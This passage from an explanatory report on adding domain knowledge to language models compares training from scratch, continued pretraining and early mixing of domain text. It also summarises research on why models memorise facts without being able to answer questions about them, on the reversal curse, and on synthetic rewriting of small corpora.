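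Counting its English training, the continued model received about nine times as much compute as the model trained from scratch on one pass over its data. Training on a trillion tokens of Portuguese might have produced a better model than either, but the researchers had only 120 billion.

### Two finance models from 2023

BloombergGPT and FinPythia show how much the costs can differ. *BloombergGPT* (2023), by Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, describes a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained from scratch. The company had 363 billion tokens of financial text from documents it had collected over decades, and it added 345 billion tokens of general text. The final model trained on 569 billion tokens over about 53 days on 512 GPUs. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million. On financial tasks, BloombergGPT clearly beat the general models of its time that the company tested, and it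 matched or beat them on general tasks.

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023) continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open general model with 6.9 billion parameters, on 23.9 billion tokens of financial news and company filings. This took 18 days on one machine with eight GPUs. Training BloombergGPT, a financial model, from scratch took about 175 times as much compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

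The resulting model, FinPythia, raised the average F1 on four financial tasks from 50.6 to 54.8, though its score on one of them, judging the sentiment of financial headlines and news, fell from 61.3 to 53.0. The overall gain is uncertain because the scores depended heavily on which five worked examples each prompt included. When Xie and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter Pythia ten times, its average score had a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

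FinPythia did pick up facts. When asked who Cathie Wood was, the original Pythia described her as the founder of an organic marketing company, while FinPythia correctly identified her as the founder and chief executive of Ark Investment Management.

BloombergGPT reported a higher average on the same four tasks (67.3), but the prompts and test examples differed and its model was seven times larger, so the results don't show which method works better. The difference in computing time matters most when knowledge goes out of date. Bloomberg's financial text ended in July 2022, and repeating an 18-day continued pretraining run on one machine is much easier than repeating BloombergGPT's 53-day run on 64.

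### What decides the choice

The amount of domain text limits the size of a model trained from scratch. BloombergGPT's developers chose its size using scaling laws, which estimate the best combination of model size and training text for a given amount of compute. For their compute budget, one such law gave 53 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter. They had only 700 billion tokens, and adding more general text would have pushed the financial share below half. At the same ratio, Peña and Herbold's corpus is enough for a model with just under 900 million parameters, and a company's million tokens of manuals would be enough for only about 50,000, far too few to be useful. The ratio is only a rough guide, especially for encoders, which seem to need more text than generative models.

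A custom tokenizer was a stronger reason to start from scratch when vocabularies were small. BERT's had about 30,000 tokens, while BloombergGPT's had 131,072 and Baichuan-M1's had 133,120. Bloomberg's tokenizer, though trained on general text, encoded an early version of the company's financial corpus in 412 billion tokens, while the tokenizers of three older models needed at least 451 billion. Baichuan's developers still thought it worthwhile to combine a general tokenizer with a medical one. In the software-engineering study, the models trained from scratch had tokenizers made for the corpus and still did worse, though Peña and Herbold note that the difference in tokenizers may explain part of the gap.

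It is often easier to pick an existing model whose tokenizer already suits the text. *GeistBERT* (2025) built its German encoder by continuing to train an earlier German model, partly to reuse that model's tokenizer. A developer can test the fit before training by running a sample of the corpus through each candidate's tokenizer and checking how many tokens it uses and how it splits the field's common terms.

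Small encoders need little enough compute that training them from scratch is practical. PubMedBERT took about five days on one machine with 16 GPUs. The compute needed rises quickly with model size, because a larger model needs more operations per token and more tokens. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) considers training from scratch impractical for most work in those fields, despite the advantage of a custom vocabulary.

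A tool that only finds gene names in abstracts can do without general knowledge, which is why PubMedBERT could do well on biomedical text alone. An assistant that has to understand users' questions, write clearly and reason about unfamiliar cases needs much broader training. For BloombergGPT and Baichuan-M1, that meant including hundreds of billions or trillions of general tokens, which few organisations can afford. Even a specialised model may benefit from some general text. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), small models adapted to code or mathematics did better in their own field when their training data still included general text than when they switched to domain text alone.

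## Would the domain text work better if it were in the original pretraining?

Domain text would probably work better in the original pretraining for a developer who is pretraining a model anyway and has a few hundred million tokens of it. The main evidence comes from DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which studies early mixing, where the domain corpus makes up a small share of the original pretraining text. DatologyAI sells data preparation to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

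### The experiment

The researchers pretrained models with the architecture of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Dolma, a general web corpus. They drew 0, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5% of the tokens from a domain set of about 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each model then trained on the domain set alone until its loss on unseen domain text stopped falling. The researchers call this last stage finetuning, but it is in effect continued pretraining, so the 0% models were trained the ordinary way.

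A small corpus has to repeat many times to fill even a small share of a long run:

passes = T · δ / D

Pretraining on T tokens with a domain share of δ makes Tδ/D passes over a domain set of D tokens. With T = 200 billion and D = 300 million, a 5% share gives about 33 passes, a 2% share gives about 13, and a 0.1% share gives less than one.

| Domain | Fall in domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to a 3B model closed |
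|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

All three columns compare models after the final stage. The saving for music means that a model with early mixing needed only about 114 billion pretraining tokens to match the ordinary model's result at 200 billion. For the last column, the researchers pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same amount of general text and then trained it on the domain set. The 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing closed 81% of the gap between the ordinary 1-billion and 3-billion models on music, and it beat the larger model on proofs.

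The falls in loss are small. For example, a 2% fall lowers a loss of 1.50 to 1.47 and perplexity from 4.48 to 4.35. Test scores moved more noticeably. A 2% share raised accuracy by up to 6 points on a multiple-choice version of MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on a music theory test. But the researchers took each model's best score from several final-stage runs. They also didn't test closed-book recall of facts from the domain text, so it is unclear how many more facts the models stored.

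### Why early repetition does less harm

A model overfits when it gets better at predicting its training documents but worse at predicting new ones. In the final stage, loss on unseen domain text started rising after about five passes. The models with a 5% share had already trained on their domain set 33 times, yet they overfitted less in that stage than models training on the text for the first time.

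DatologyAI attributes this to the general text. When 95 of every 100 tokens come from the web, an update that only helps the model memorise one chemistry document competes with everything else the model is learning. In the final stage, the model can memorise without that competition. A model that had domain text mixed into its pretraining also starts the final stage with a lower domain loss, so its parameters change less and it forgets less general knowledge. Domain shares of up to 5% barely affected loss on general text during pretraining, though 10% clearly raised it.

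One result supports this explanation. The models with early mixing had a lower loss on unseen domain text than the models without it when both had the same loss on the domain text they trained on. Adding general text to the final stage instead slowed overfitting but didn't close the gap, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

### A formula for overfitting

Standard scaling laws assume that loss keeps falling with more training, so they can't describe a loss that falls and then rises. The researchers added a second term:

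L(T, δ) = A · T^(−p) + C + G · T^q

The first two terms are the loss on the domain text used for training, which falls as pretraining goes on. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen domain text, and it grows. Both p and q are positive, and all the constants except A depend on the domain share δ. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss on unseen domain text is lowest at T = (pA / qG)^(1/(p+q)). When the share is larger, the gap grows faster and the best stopping point comes sooner.

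For the music corpus, the researchers fitted the formula to runs with shares of up to 5%. It correctly predicted that a 10% run would start to overfit around 70 billion tokens. Combined with another curve for the effect of the final stage, it also predicted that a 2% share would overtake 5% around 280 billion tokens. A developer could therefore use a few short runs to choose a share.

### When early mixing helps less

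Mixing domain text into the original pretraining adds little if the general corpus already covers the domain. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation with 160-million-parameter models, the benefit of mixing in translated sentence pairs rose from about 2% to about 5% as the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%.

It is hard to tell in advance how well a corpus covers a domain. Five measures of text similarity tracked the benefit closely in the Japanese experiment, but they gave different answers about which of the three main domains was closest to web text. One of them, based on how easily a classifier could tell two corpora apart, ranked the domains in almost the reverse of the correct order. The measure that ranked them correctly was the loss an ordinary model reached after training on the domain set. Three domains are too few to establish a rule, but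 a developer can measure that loss in one run that takes little compute.

Very small corpora repeat too often when they are mixed in throughout pretraining. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music, early mixing helped at 40 billion pretraining tokens, but the benefit shrank in longer runs and sometimes became a loss. At 200 billion tokens, even a 0.1% share means 67 passes over the 3-million-token set. For the 30-million-token set, it worked better to pretrain on general text for 180 billion tokens and then add 1% domain text for the last 20 billion. The 3-million-token set, about the size of many organisations' collections, overfitted even then.

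*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports a similar limit for individual facts, which it inserted into 58 billion tokens of pretraining text between 10 and 10,000 times each. Recall improved with repetition up to a point, then collapsed and eventually fell below that of a model that had never seen the insertions. Larger models reached their best recall with fewer repetitions.

### Other tests of timing

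Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested timing independently at a smaller scale. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million tokens of distinct text from the target domain. Their baseline saved all the target text for the end, and they measured how many times more of it the baseline would need to match the loss of each alternative. Keeping the target text at the end but mixing in general text gave figures of 1.85 for mathematics, 2.06 for instruction-following examples and 1.53 for code. Moving some of the target text earlier raised the figures for mathematics and instruction-following to 2.49 and 4.80, but code stayed at 1.53.

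Code was the domain furthest from the general corpus, so it should have gained the most if DatologyAI's pattern held. Its tiny corpus may partly explain why it didn't, though the mathematics set was just as small and did gain. Distance from web text alone is therefore not a reliable guide to which domains will gain.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* includes an experiment on when to introduce code during a run of 128 billion tokens. A share of 80% code gave the best results on a Python task when it started early. When it started after 105 billion tokens, it did much worse than a 10% share, so a developer can't make up for a late start with a larger share of code. The study also found that models do better if they keep some general text, but timing may explain some of the difference. The mixed model started on code after 12.6 billion tokens, while the model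 that switched to code alone started after 83 billion.

Training on one kind of text first can also make a model learn later text less well. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of a run and mostly on English for the second. All ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English throughout. Replacing 30% of the updates with batches of English from the start narrowed the gap. Neither comparison held the amount of English constant, so some of the improvement must come from training on more of it.

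In simpler classification tests, Harwani and Zheng found that smaller models needed more of this early exposure, but DatologyAI found that early mixing helped larger models more. The two studies probably measure different problems. Small models run short of capacity when the second corpus is large, and large models more easily memorise a tiny one.

### Do models become worse at learning new facts?

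Early mixing would have another advantage if models became harder to teach as pretraining went on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this in the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store many facts. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m

The vectors v are fixed after training, and the weights c depend on the input x. For each layer, the researchers averaged the size of each weight over 2,000 pretraining documents, scaled the averages to add up to 1, and computed their entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Knowledge entropy is the sum of these entropies over all layers. A layer with four vectors would have an entropy of 1.39 if it used them equally, and 0.17 if one vector took 97% of the weight and the others 1% each. Training changes a vector in proportion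 to its weight, so when entropy is low, training on new facts keeps overwriting the same few vectors.

Knowledge entropy fell throughout the pretraining of two OLMo models, although it fell by less than 1% in the 1-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues continued pretraining saved copies of the 1-billion-parameter model on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, into which they had inserted passages about invented subjects. They scored each copy by the log-probability it gave to the right answers about those subjects. The score improved by 25.2% for an early copy saved at step 118,000 and by 18.8% for the final copy, saved at step 738,000. The final copy also lost 19.5% of its general ability, compared with 10.5% for the early copy.

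The learning rate accounts for much of this. When the researchers cut it to a quarter, the early copy improved by 21.6% and the final copy by 22.6%, though the final copy still forgot more. Entropy and learning ability both decline over a run, so a correlation between them doesn't show that one causes the other. The researchers tested the link directly by boosting the least-used half of the final copy's weights. It then learned more and forgot less, but still did worse than a copy from the middle of pretraining.

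Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that long pretraining can make a model easier to damage with later changes to its parameters. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter version did not show this decline. In much smaller models, random parameter changes of a fixed size did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained.

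Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the point at which learning ability starts to decline. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time, and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got slower. The decline began after about

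n = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. This gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion, but both figures extrapolate well beyond the models tested. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a cooled learning rate can't be the only cause. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together.

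Real models still learn after very long pretraining, but some learn little. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six open models on web pages published after their original training data ended. On questions about later news, F1 rose by 9 points for OLMo2-7B and 7 for Gemma-3-1B, while Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse. Models with more pretraining tokens per parameter tended to gain less, but Llama-3.1-8B also gained little, despite having fewer tokens per parameter than the smaller OLMo2 model. The models also differ in many other ways.

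Developers may be able to limit the problem. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers pretrained nine 1-billion-parameter models and then trained them on reasoning examples. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, gave better results after the second stage. The model that performed best before that stage wasn't always the best after it.

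### Who can use early mixing

Few organisations pretrain their own models, and those that do would still need continued pretraining or another full run to add documents written after the first run ended.

DatologyAI argues that mixing in the domain text early can still be cheaper. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model costs more than adapting an existing 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. It estimates that the savings cover the extra cost after about a trillion tokens of use. That would take about 270 years for a company whose 1,000 employees each used 10,000 tokens a day, but under three years for a service that handles a billion tokens a day.

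The estimate also depends on the small model being as good as the large one. The experiment's 3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3.2, which comes in a similar size and is free to download, was trained on up to 9 trillion. On the other hand, the pretraining runs stopped while the learning rate was still near its peak, so the ordinary models were probably easier to adapt than most released ones. DatologyAI did not compare its small models with a downloaded one.

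Specialization can also begin partway through pretraining. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) describes training one model briefly on all domains, then copying it and continuing each copy on a single domain. This method reached the same performance as ordinary pretraining with less data.

Anyone who can't change the pretraining can look for a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell, as Wang and colleagues recommended. Kotha and Liang's results support that advice. When general and domain training shared one learning-rate schedule, with a short decay at the end, their models needed 2.8 to 9.9 times less target text than when domain training restarted from a model whose learning rate had fully decayed. The gain was largest for code, the domain that early mixing hadn't helped.

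## Why can a model recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it?

A model learns to predict each word of a document from the words before it, so it can tie a fact to the surrounding sentences instead of to the person or thing the fact describes. A question often contains little more than the name, which may not be enough for the model to recall the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed an extreme case of this in small models trained from scratch on invented biographies. Models with general pretraining do much better on simple questions about new text, but they still struggle to combine new facts or to identify a person or thing from a new fact about it.

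### The biography experiment

When a model correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have drawn the answer from a biography or seen the same question in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li couldn't tell which had happened with internet text, so they invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and six facts: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a work city that depended on the employer. A program wrote one biography per person, always giving the facts in the same order and using one of about 50 templates for each sentence.

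Their sample biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The rest refers to her as "she" and describes her early years in Princeton, New Jersey, her Communications studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California. The biographies average 73 tokens, so the whole corpus is about 7.3 million tokens, a size that a small organisation could assemble.

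The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them.

After pretraining, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Full fine-tuning on questions about half of the people taught it nearly all of those answers, but it averaged only 9.7% on questions about the other half. Most of that came from birth dates, where it scored 33%, probably because the date always comes straight after the name. It averaged about 5% on the other five questions, and always answering "New York" would have scored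 13.7% on the city of work. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the text, did no better, and none of the other fine-tuning settings the researchers tried helped.

### What changes when the text varies

The researchers then changed only the pretraining text and repeated the experiment.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
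| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences once didn't help, because each person still had only one version of their biography. Adding a French translation raised accuracy to about 40%. With one fixed biography per person, repeating the full name in every sentence instead of using "she" raised accuracy on the employer from about 1% to 50%, but accuracy on the city of work stayed at chance. Even with five wordings and repeated names, accuracy reached only 27% on the city, compared with 92% on the employer. The employer always came just before the city and determined it, so the model had learned which city goes with which company rather than with which person. Shuffling the sentences of the five wordings raised accuracy on the city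 to 99%.

The fixed order is so harmful because it lets the model predict a person's employer without using their name. The biographies use 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city that come before the employer almost always identify one person. The training objective doesn't push the model to use the name instead. If the employer comes first in some biographies, however, the model can predict it there only from the name.

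*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapted the same biographies, also found that without enough variation in the text, a model just memorises the text and doesn't acquire the knowledge in it.

### Where the model stores a fact

To test this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. They froze each pretrained model, fed it biographies, and trained probes to predict all six facts at six points in the text, each just before one of the facts. If the model had linked Anya's employer to her name, a probe should have predicted "Meta Platforms" before any of the other facts appeared.

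When models trained on one fixed biography per person, probes predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When models trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly from the first point probed. In another test, the models were given only a person's name. Probe accuracy in that test closely tracked accuracy on questions after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning can draw out facts stored at the name but can't move facts stored elsewhere.

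Switching to an encoder model did not solve the problem. The model answered questions about birth dates and majors well but did badly on most other facts. In a birthplace such as "Bellevue, WA", a missing city is easiest to predict from the state beside it, so training did little to link the city to the person.

### Mixed training and the "celebrity" effect

Adding questions to the pretraining text largely avoids the failure, even when each person has only one biography. In this approach, called mixed training, the researchers trained a new model on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people, at about four questions per biography. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, the score was 77.7%.

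The model first learned facts about the people in the training questions from the questions themselves. Its accuracy on their biographies rose later, and its accuracy on questions about everyone else rose last. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student preparing for an exam with past papers. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained models with 20 to 210 million parameters on biographies and questions together. These models reached about 80% on unseen questions under a more lenient score that gives credit for partial matches.

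A model can also learn to store facts by name from other people's biographies. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original 100,000 people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies were unchanged. Replacing the celebrities with Wikipedia articles and books did not have this effect, so the varied text had to resemble the text containing the facts to be learned.

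This result gives a reason to expect less of this problem in continued pretraining. A general model has already read about many real people, companies and places in different wordings, and has seen many questions with answers, so it may have already learned to connect facts to names.

### What happens in models that already have general pretraining

Repeat experiments confirm that the failure is smaller in pretrained models, though its size varies widely. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of two models on biographies of 1,000 invented people. They then trained the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, asking for each fact in five ways.

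| Model | Versions of each biography | Before training on questions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion parameters | One | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion parameters | Three | 24.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Three | 54.3% | 94.2% |

Llama 2 answered nearly 90% of the questions after seeing one version of each biography, compared with 9.7% in the original experiment. Part of the difference may come from the number of biographies, since 1,000 are easier to keep apart than 100,000. Adding two more wordings raised the final scores of Llama 2 and Qwen 2 by less than five points each. General pretraining doesn't guarantee success, since Qwen 2 also had it and still missed almost half of the questions.

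In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trained copies of three pretrained models, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Some copies trained on the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people, while others trained on a mix of the biographies and questions. Both groups memorised the biographies well, but the mixed group scored more than 38 points higher on questions about the other half of the people.

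Using probes, they found the same kind of storage problem as in the models trained from scratch. In Llama 3.2, they compared the model's internal state just before it stated a person's job in a biography with its state when answering a question about that job. After mixed training, the two states were similar enough for recall to succeed for 76% of people, compared with 20% after two-stage training. They also tested how well a probe could predict the job from just the name and a phrase such as "was involved in work as". After mixed training, this probe did 82% as well as one that could use the whole preceding biography, compared with 48% after two-stage training, so much of the information in the two-stage model still depended on the surrounding text.

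Mixing questions with documents helped much less when the documents were real, raising accuracy by about 10 points compared with 77 in the original experiment. When Jiang and colleagues mixed their film articles with questions instead of training on the questions afterwards, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and from 46.4% to 57.1% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Training on questions before the documents raised both scores further, but the larger model still scored well below the 78.2% it reached when given the article.

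Because of its general pretraining, a downloaded model that is trained further should therefore answer questions with better than near-zero accuracy. But a company with only one description of each product can still expect its model to miss questions about many facts that it could complete word for word in the original text.

### Using a stored fact

A model that can recall a fact can't necessarily reason with it. In a second part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that had trained on five shuffled biographies per person and could answer direct questions almost perfectly. They fine-tuned these models on simple tasks that required one more step, such as deciding whether Anya was born in an even month. After training on questions about 10,000 people, the models answered 75.9% of the birth-month questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They needed questions about 50,000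 people to reach 95.3%, although the task was only to sort 12 months into two groups.

Comparisons were harder. The researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. After training on 50,000 people, the models scored 53.9%, barely above guessing. When they wrote down the two majors before answering, they scored 99.6%. Practice in writing down the facts didn't help them when they had to answer immediately. They even struggled to give a person's birth year, though they could recite the full date, because the year came after the month and day in the training text.

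GPT-4 showed the same weakness in 2023. It could state celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but it was right 52.3% of the time when it had to say which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older without writing out the dates.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which removes much of this difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models answered questions about stored knowledge better than ordinary instruction-tuned models because they worked through related facts first. Telling the ordinary models to do the same narrowed the gap substantially, so they already had much of the knowledge but needed a better way to reach it.

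Models can recall newly learned facts and still fail questions that require chaining them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught new biomedical and academic facts to six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It was then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. The models recalled 97 to 99.8% of the individual facts but answered only 5 to 18% of the chained questions. They scored 77 to 98% on questions that asked what two entities had in common, such as which protein carries two particular drugs. Those questions were easier because they often had the same answer as a question the models had already learned.

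A model processes its input through a series of layers, and the researchers suspected that it had stored the new facts in layers where it couldn't combine them. They copied the model's internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another and let the model continue. The copying added no new information, but it raised accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 12.4% to 50.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also helped much more than asking the models to reason step by step. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose the most effective layers after seeing the results.

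During training, the facts gradually became usable in more layers, but this often stopped too soon. Once a model answers the training questions correctly, the loss is close to zero, so further training changes the model little. Dai and colleagues therefore added a training objective that makes the representation in a middle layer more like the one in a deeper layer where the model stores the fact. This nearly doubled the Qwen models' accuracy on chained questions. The training facts were short questions and answers, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with whole documents.

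Varied text alone doesn't seem to solve this. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), GPT-2 models trained on varied biographies answered questions about single facts almost perfectly. But after fine-tuning on such questions, they did no better than chance on questions that combined two or three facts. The pretraining data had to include such combinations, a requirement most company documents would not meet.

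Giving a model the text in its prompt often works better than training on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that large pretrained models could generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it. Fine-tuning gave better results when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn with the text in its prompt.

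### The reversal curse

A model that learns that A is B often can't say that B is A. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that when asked who had directed the film, the models were no more likely to give Barrington's name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

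*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal test in terms of a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of", because swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always make a valid reversal. For example, "Paris is a city" doesn't mean that a city is Paris.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained on their biographies, which always began with the person's name. When given all six facts about a person and asked for just the first name, the models had near-zero accuracy, even with varied text and mixed training. Accuracy improved only when some of the facts came before the name in the training text. GPT-4 could produce the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous sentence 0.8% of the time.

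The failure seems to come from the order of words in the training text. If the text names a director before a film, next-token training teaches the model to predict the film from the director's name, but not the director's name from the film. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) distinguished this explanation from the possibility that models don't understand inverse relations. When models saw facts in both orders, their accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions.

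More recent pretrained models still have the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on invented facts, many of them in both directions so that it could learn that the relations were reversible. On facts it had seen in only one direction, its accuracy in reverse was close to zero. They then preceded each passage with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model sometimes had to predict the name from the description. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The encoder BERT-Large reached 86.4% and 60.2%.

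Reverse accuracy fell to zero in every case where the name was never hidden. Even when reversal worked, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. In Gemma, a probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The probe looked only for linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated link.

Allen-Zhu and Li went too far in concluding that language models can't search their knowledge in reverse because they read and write from left to right. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a pretrained left-to-right model's accuracy on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing only its fine-tuning data. The model had a billion parameters. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) describes a model redesigned to represent a concept consistently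 whether it comes first or second in a sentence. The new design worked on the reversal task, but the model had to be told where the concepts were in each sentence, which would be hard to do with ordinary documents.

The more practical remedies put the reverse order into the training text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest rewriting important documents so that some facts come before the name, or adding line numbers. GPT-4 could find the verse before a given Bible verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Numbered clauses in a contract or steps in a manual might help in the same way, as long as the numbers appear both before and after the text they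 identify.

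## Does rewriting the corpus many times make its facts usable?

Rewriting a small corpus many times makes most of its plainly stated facts usable, but the best results have required hundreds or thousands of times as much text as the original. Developers generate the new text with a language model, sometimes the one they are about to train. The biography experiments suggested this approach, and Thomson's developers used it for part of their corpus.

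### How many exposures a fact needs

A famous fact, such as the capital of France, appears on the web in thousands of different sentences, while a manual may give the right pressure for a valve only once. Even a few exposures may not be enough. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Every mainstream model is trained on Wikipedia several times during pretraining, yet Llama 3.1 8B, an open general model with 8 billion parameters, answered only 7.4% of them.

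Yang and colleagues say a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied versions of each fact, but they took that figure from earlier work. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on different numbers of rewrites of 200 short Wikipedia passages, then asked it 974 questions without the passages. The model scored 31.3% before this training, 58.2% with five rewrites of each passage, 70.7% with 27 and 91.3% with 3,200. The last score almost equals the 91.4% that the original model reached with the passage in its prompt. The average gain per added rewrite shrank as the number of rewrites grew.

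Experiments on real news articles showed a similar pattern. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) used 117 articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions about each. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose own training data ended in September 2022, before the articles were published. They trained it on the original articles plus 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 generated versions of each.

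Training on the originals alone helped only a little, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of rewritten versions. Using four different prompts worked better than repeating a single request for a paraphrase. The four prompts asked for a text simple enough for a toddler, a clear one in the style of Wikipedia, a terse and difficult one, and a set of questions and answers. Training on these versions came within a few points of the score the original model got when given the right article. Abonizio and colleagues find the number of versions needed surprising, since one or two ought to be enough to learn a small piece of information.

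### EntiGraph

There are only so many ways to paraphrase a document, so paraphrases run out of variety. Yang and colleagues designed EntiGraph to get its variety from the people, places and ideas in a document. A language model first lists these entities. The program then picks two or three of them, gives the model the document again, and asks how they relate in it. A document with 50 entities has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triplets, so the method can produce a lot of text before it has to reuse a combination.

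The researchers used EntiGraph with GPT-4 Turbo to turn 1.3 million tokens of articles and short books into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text, with some replay, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test. Closed-book accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the original text alone lowered accuracy below 39.5%. Each doubling of the EntiGraph text added roughly the same number of points. Paraphrases improved the score so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

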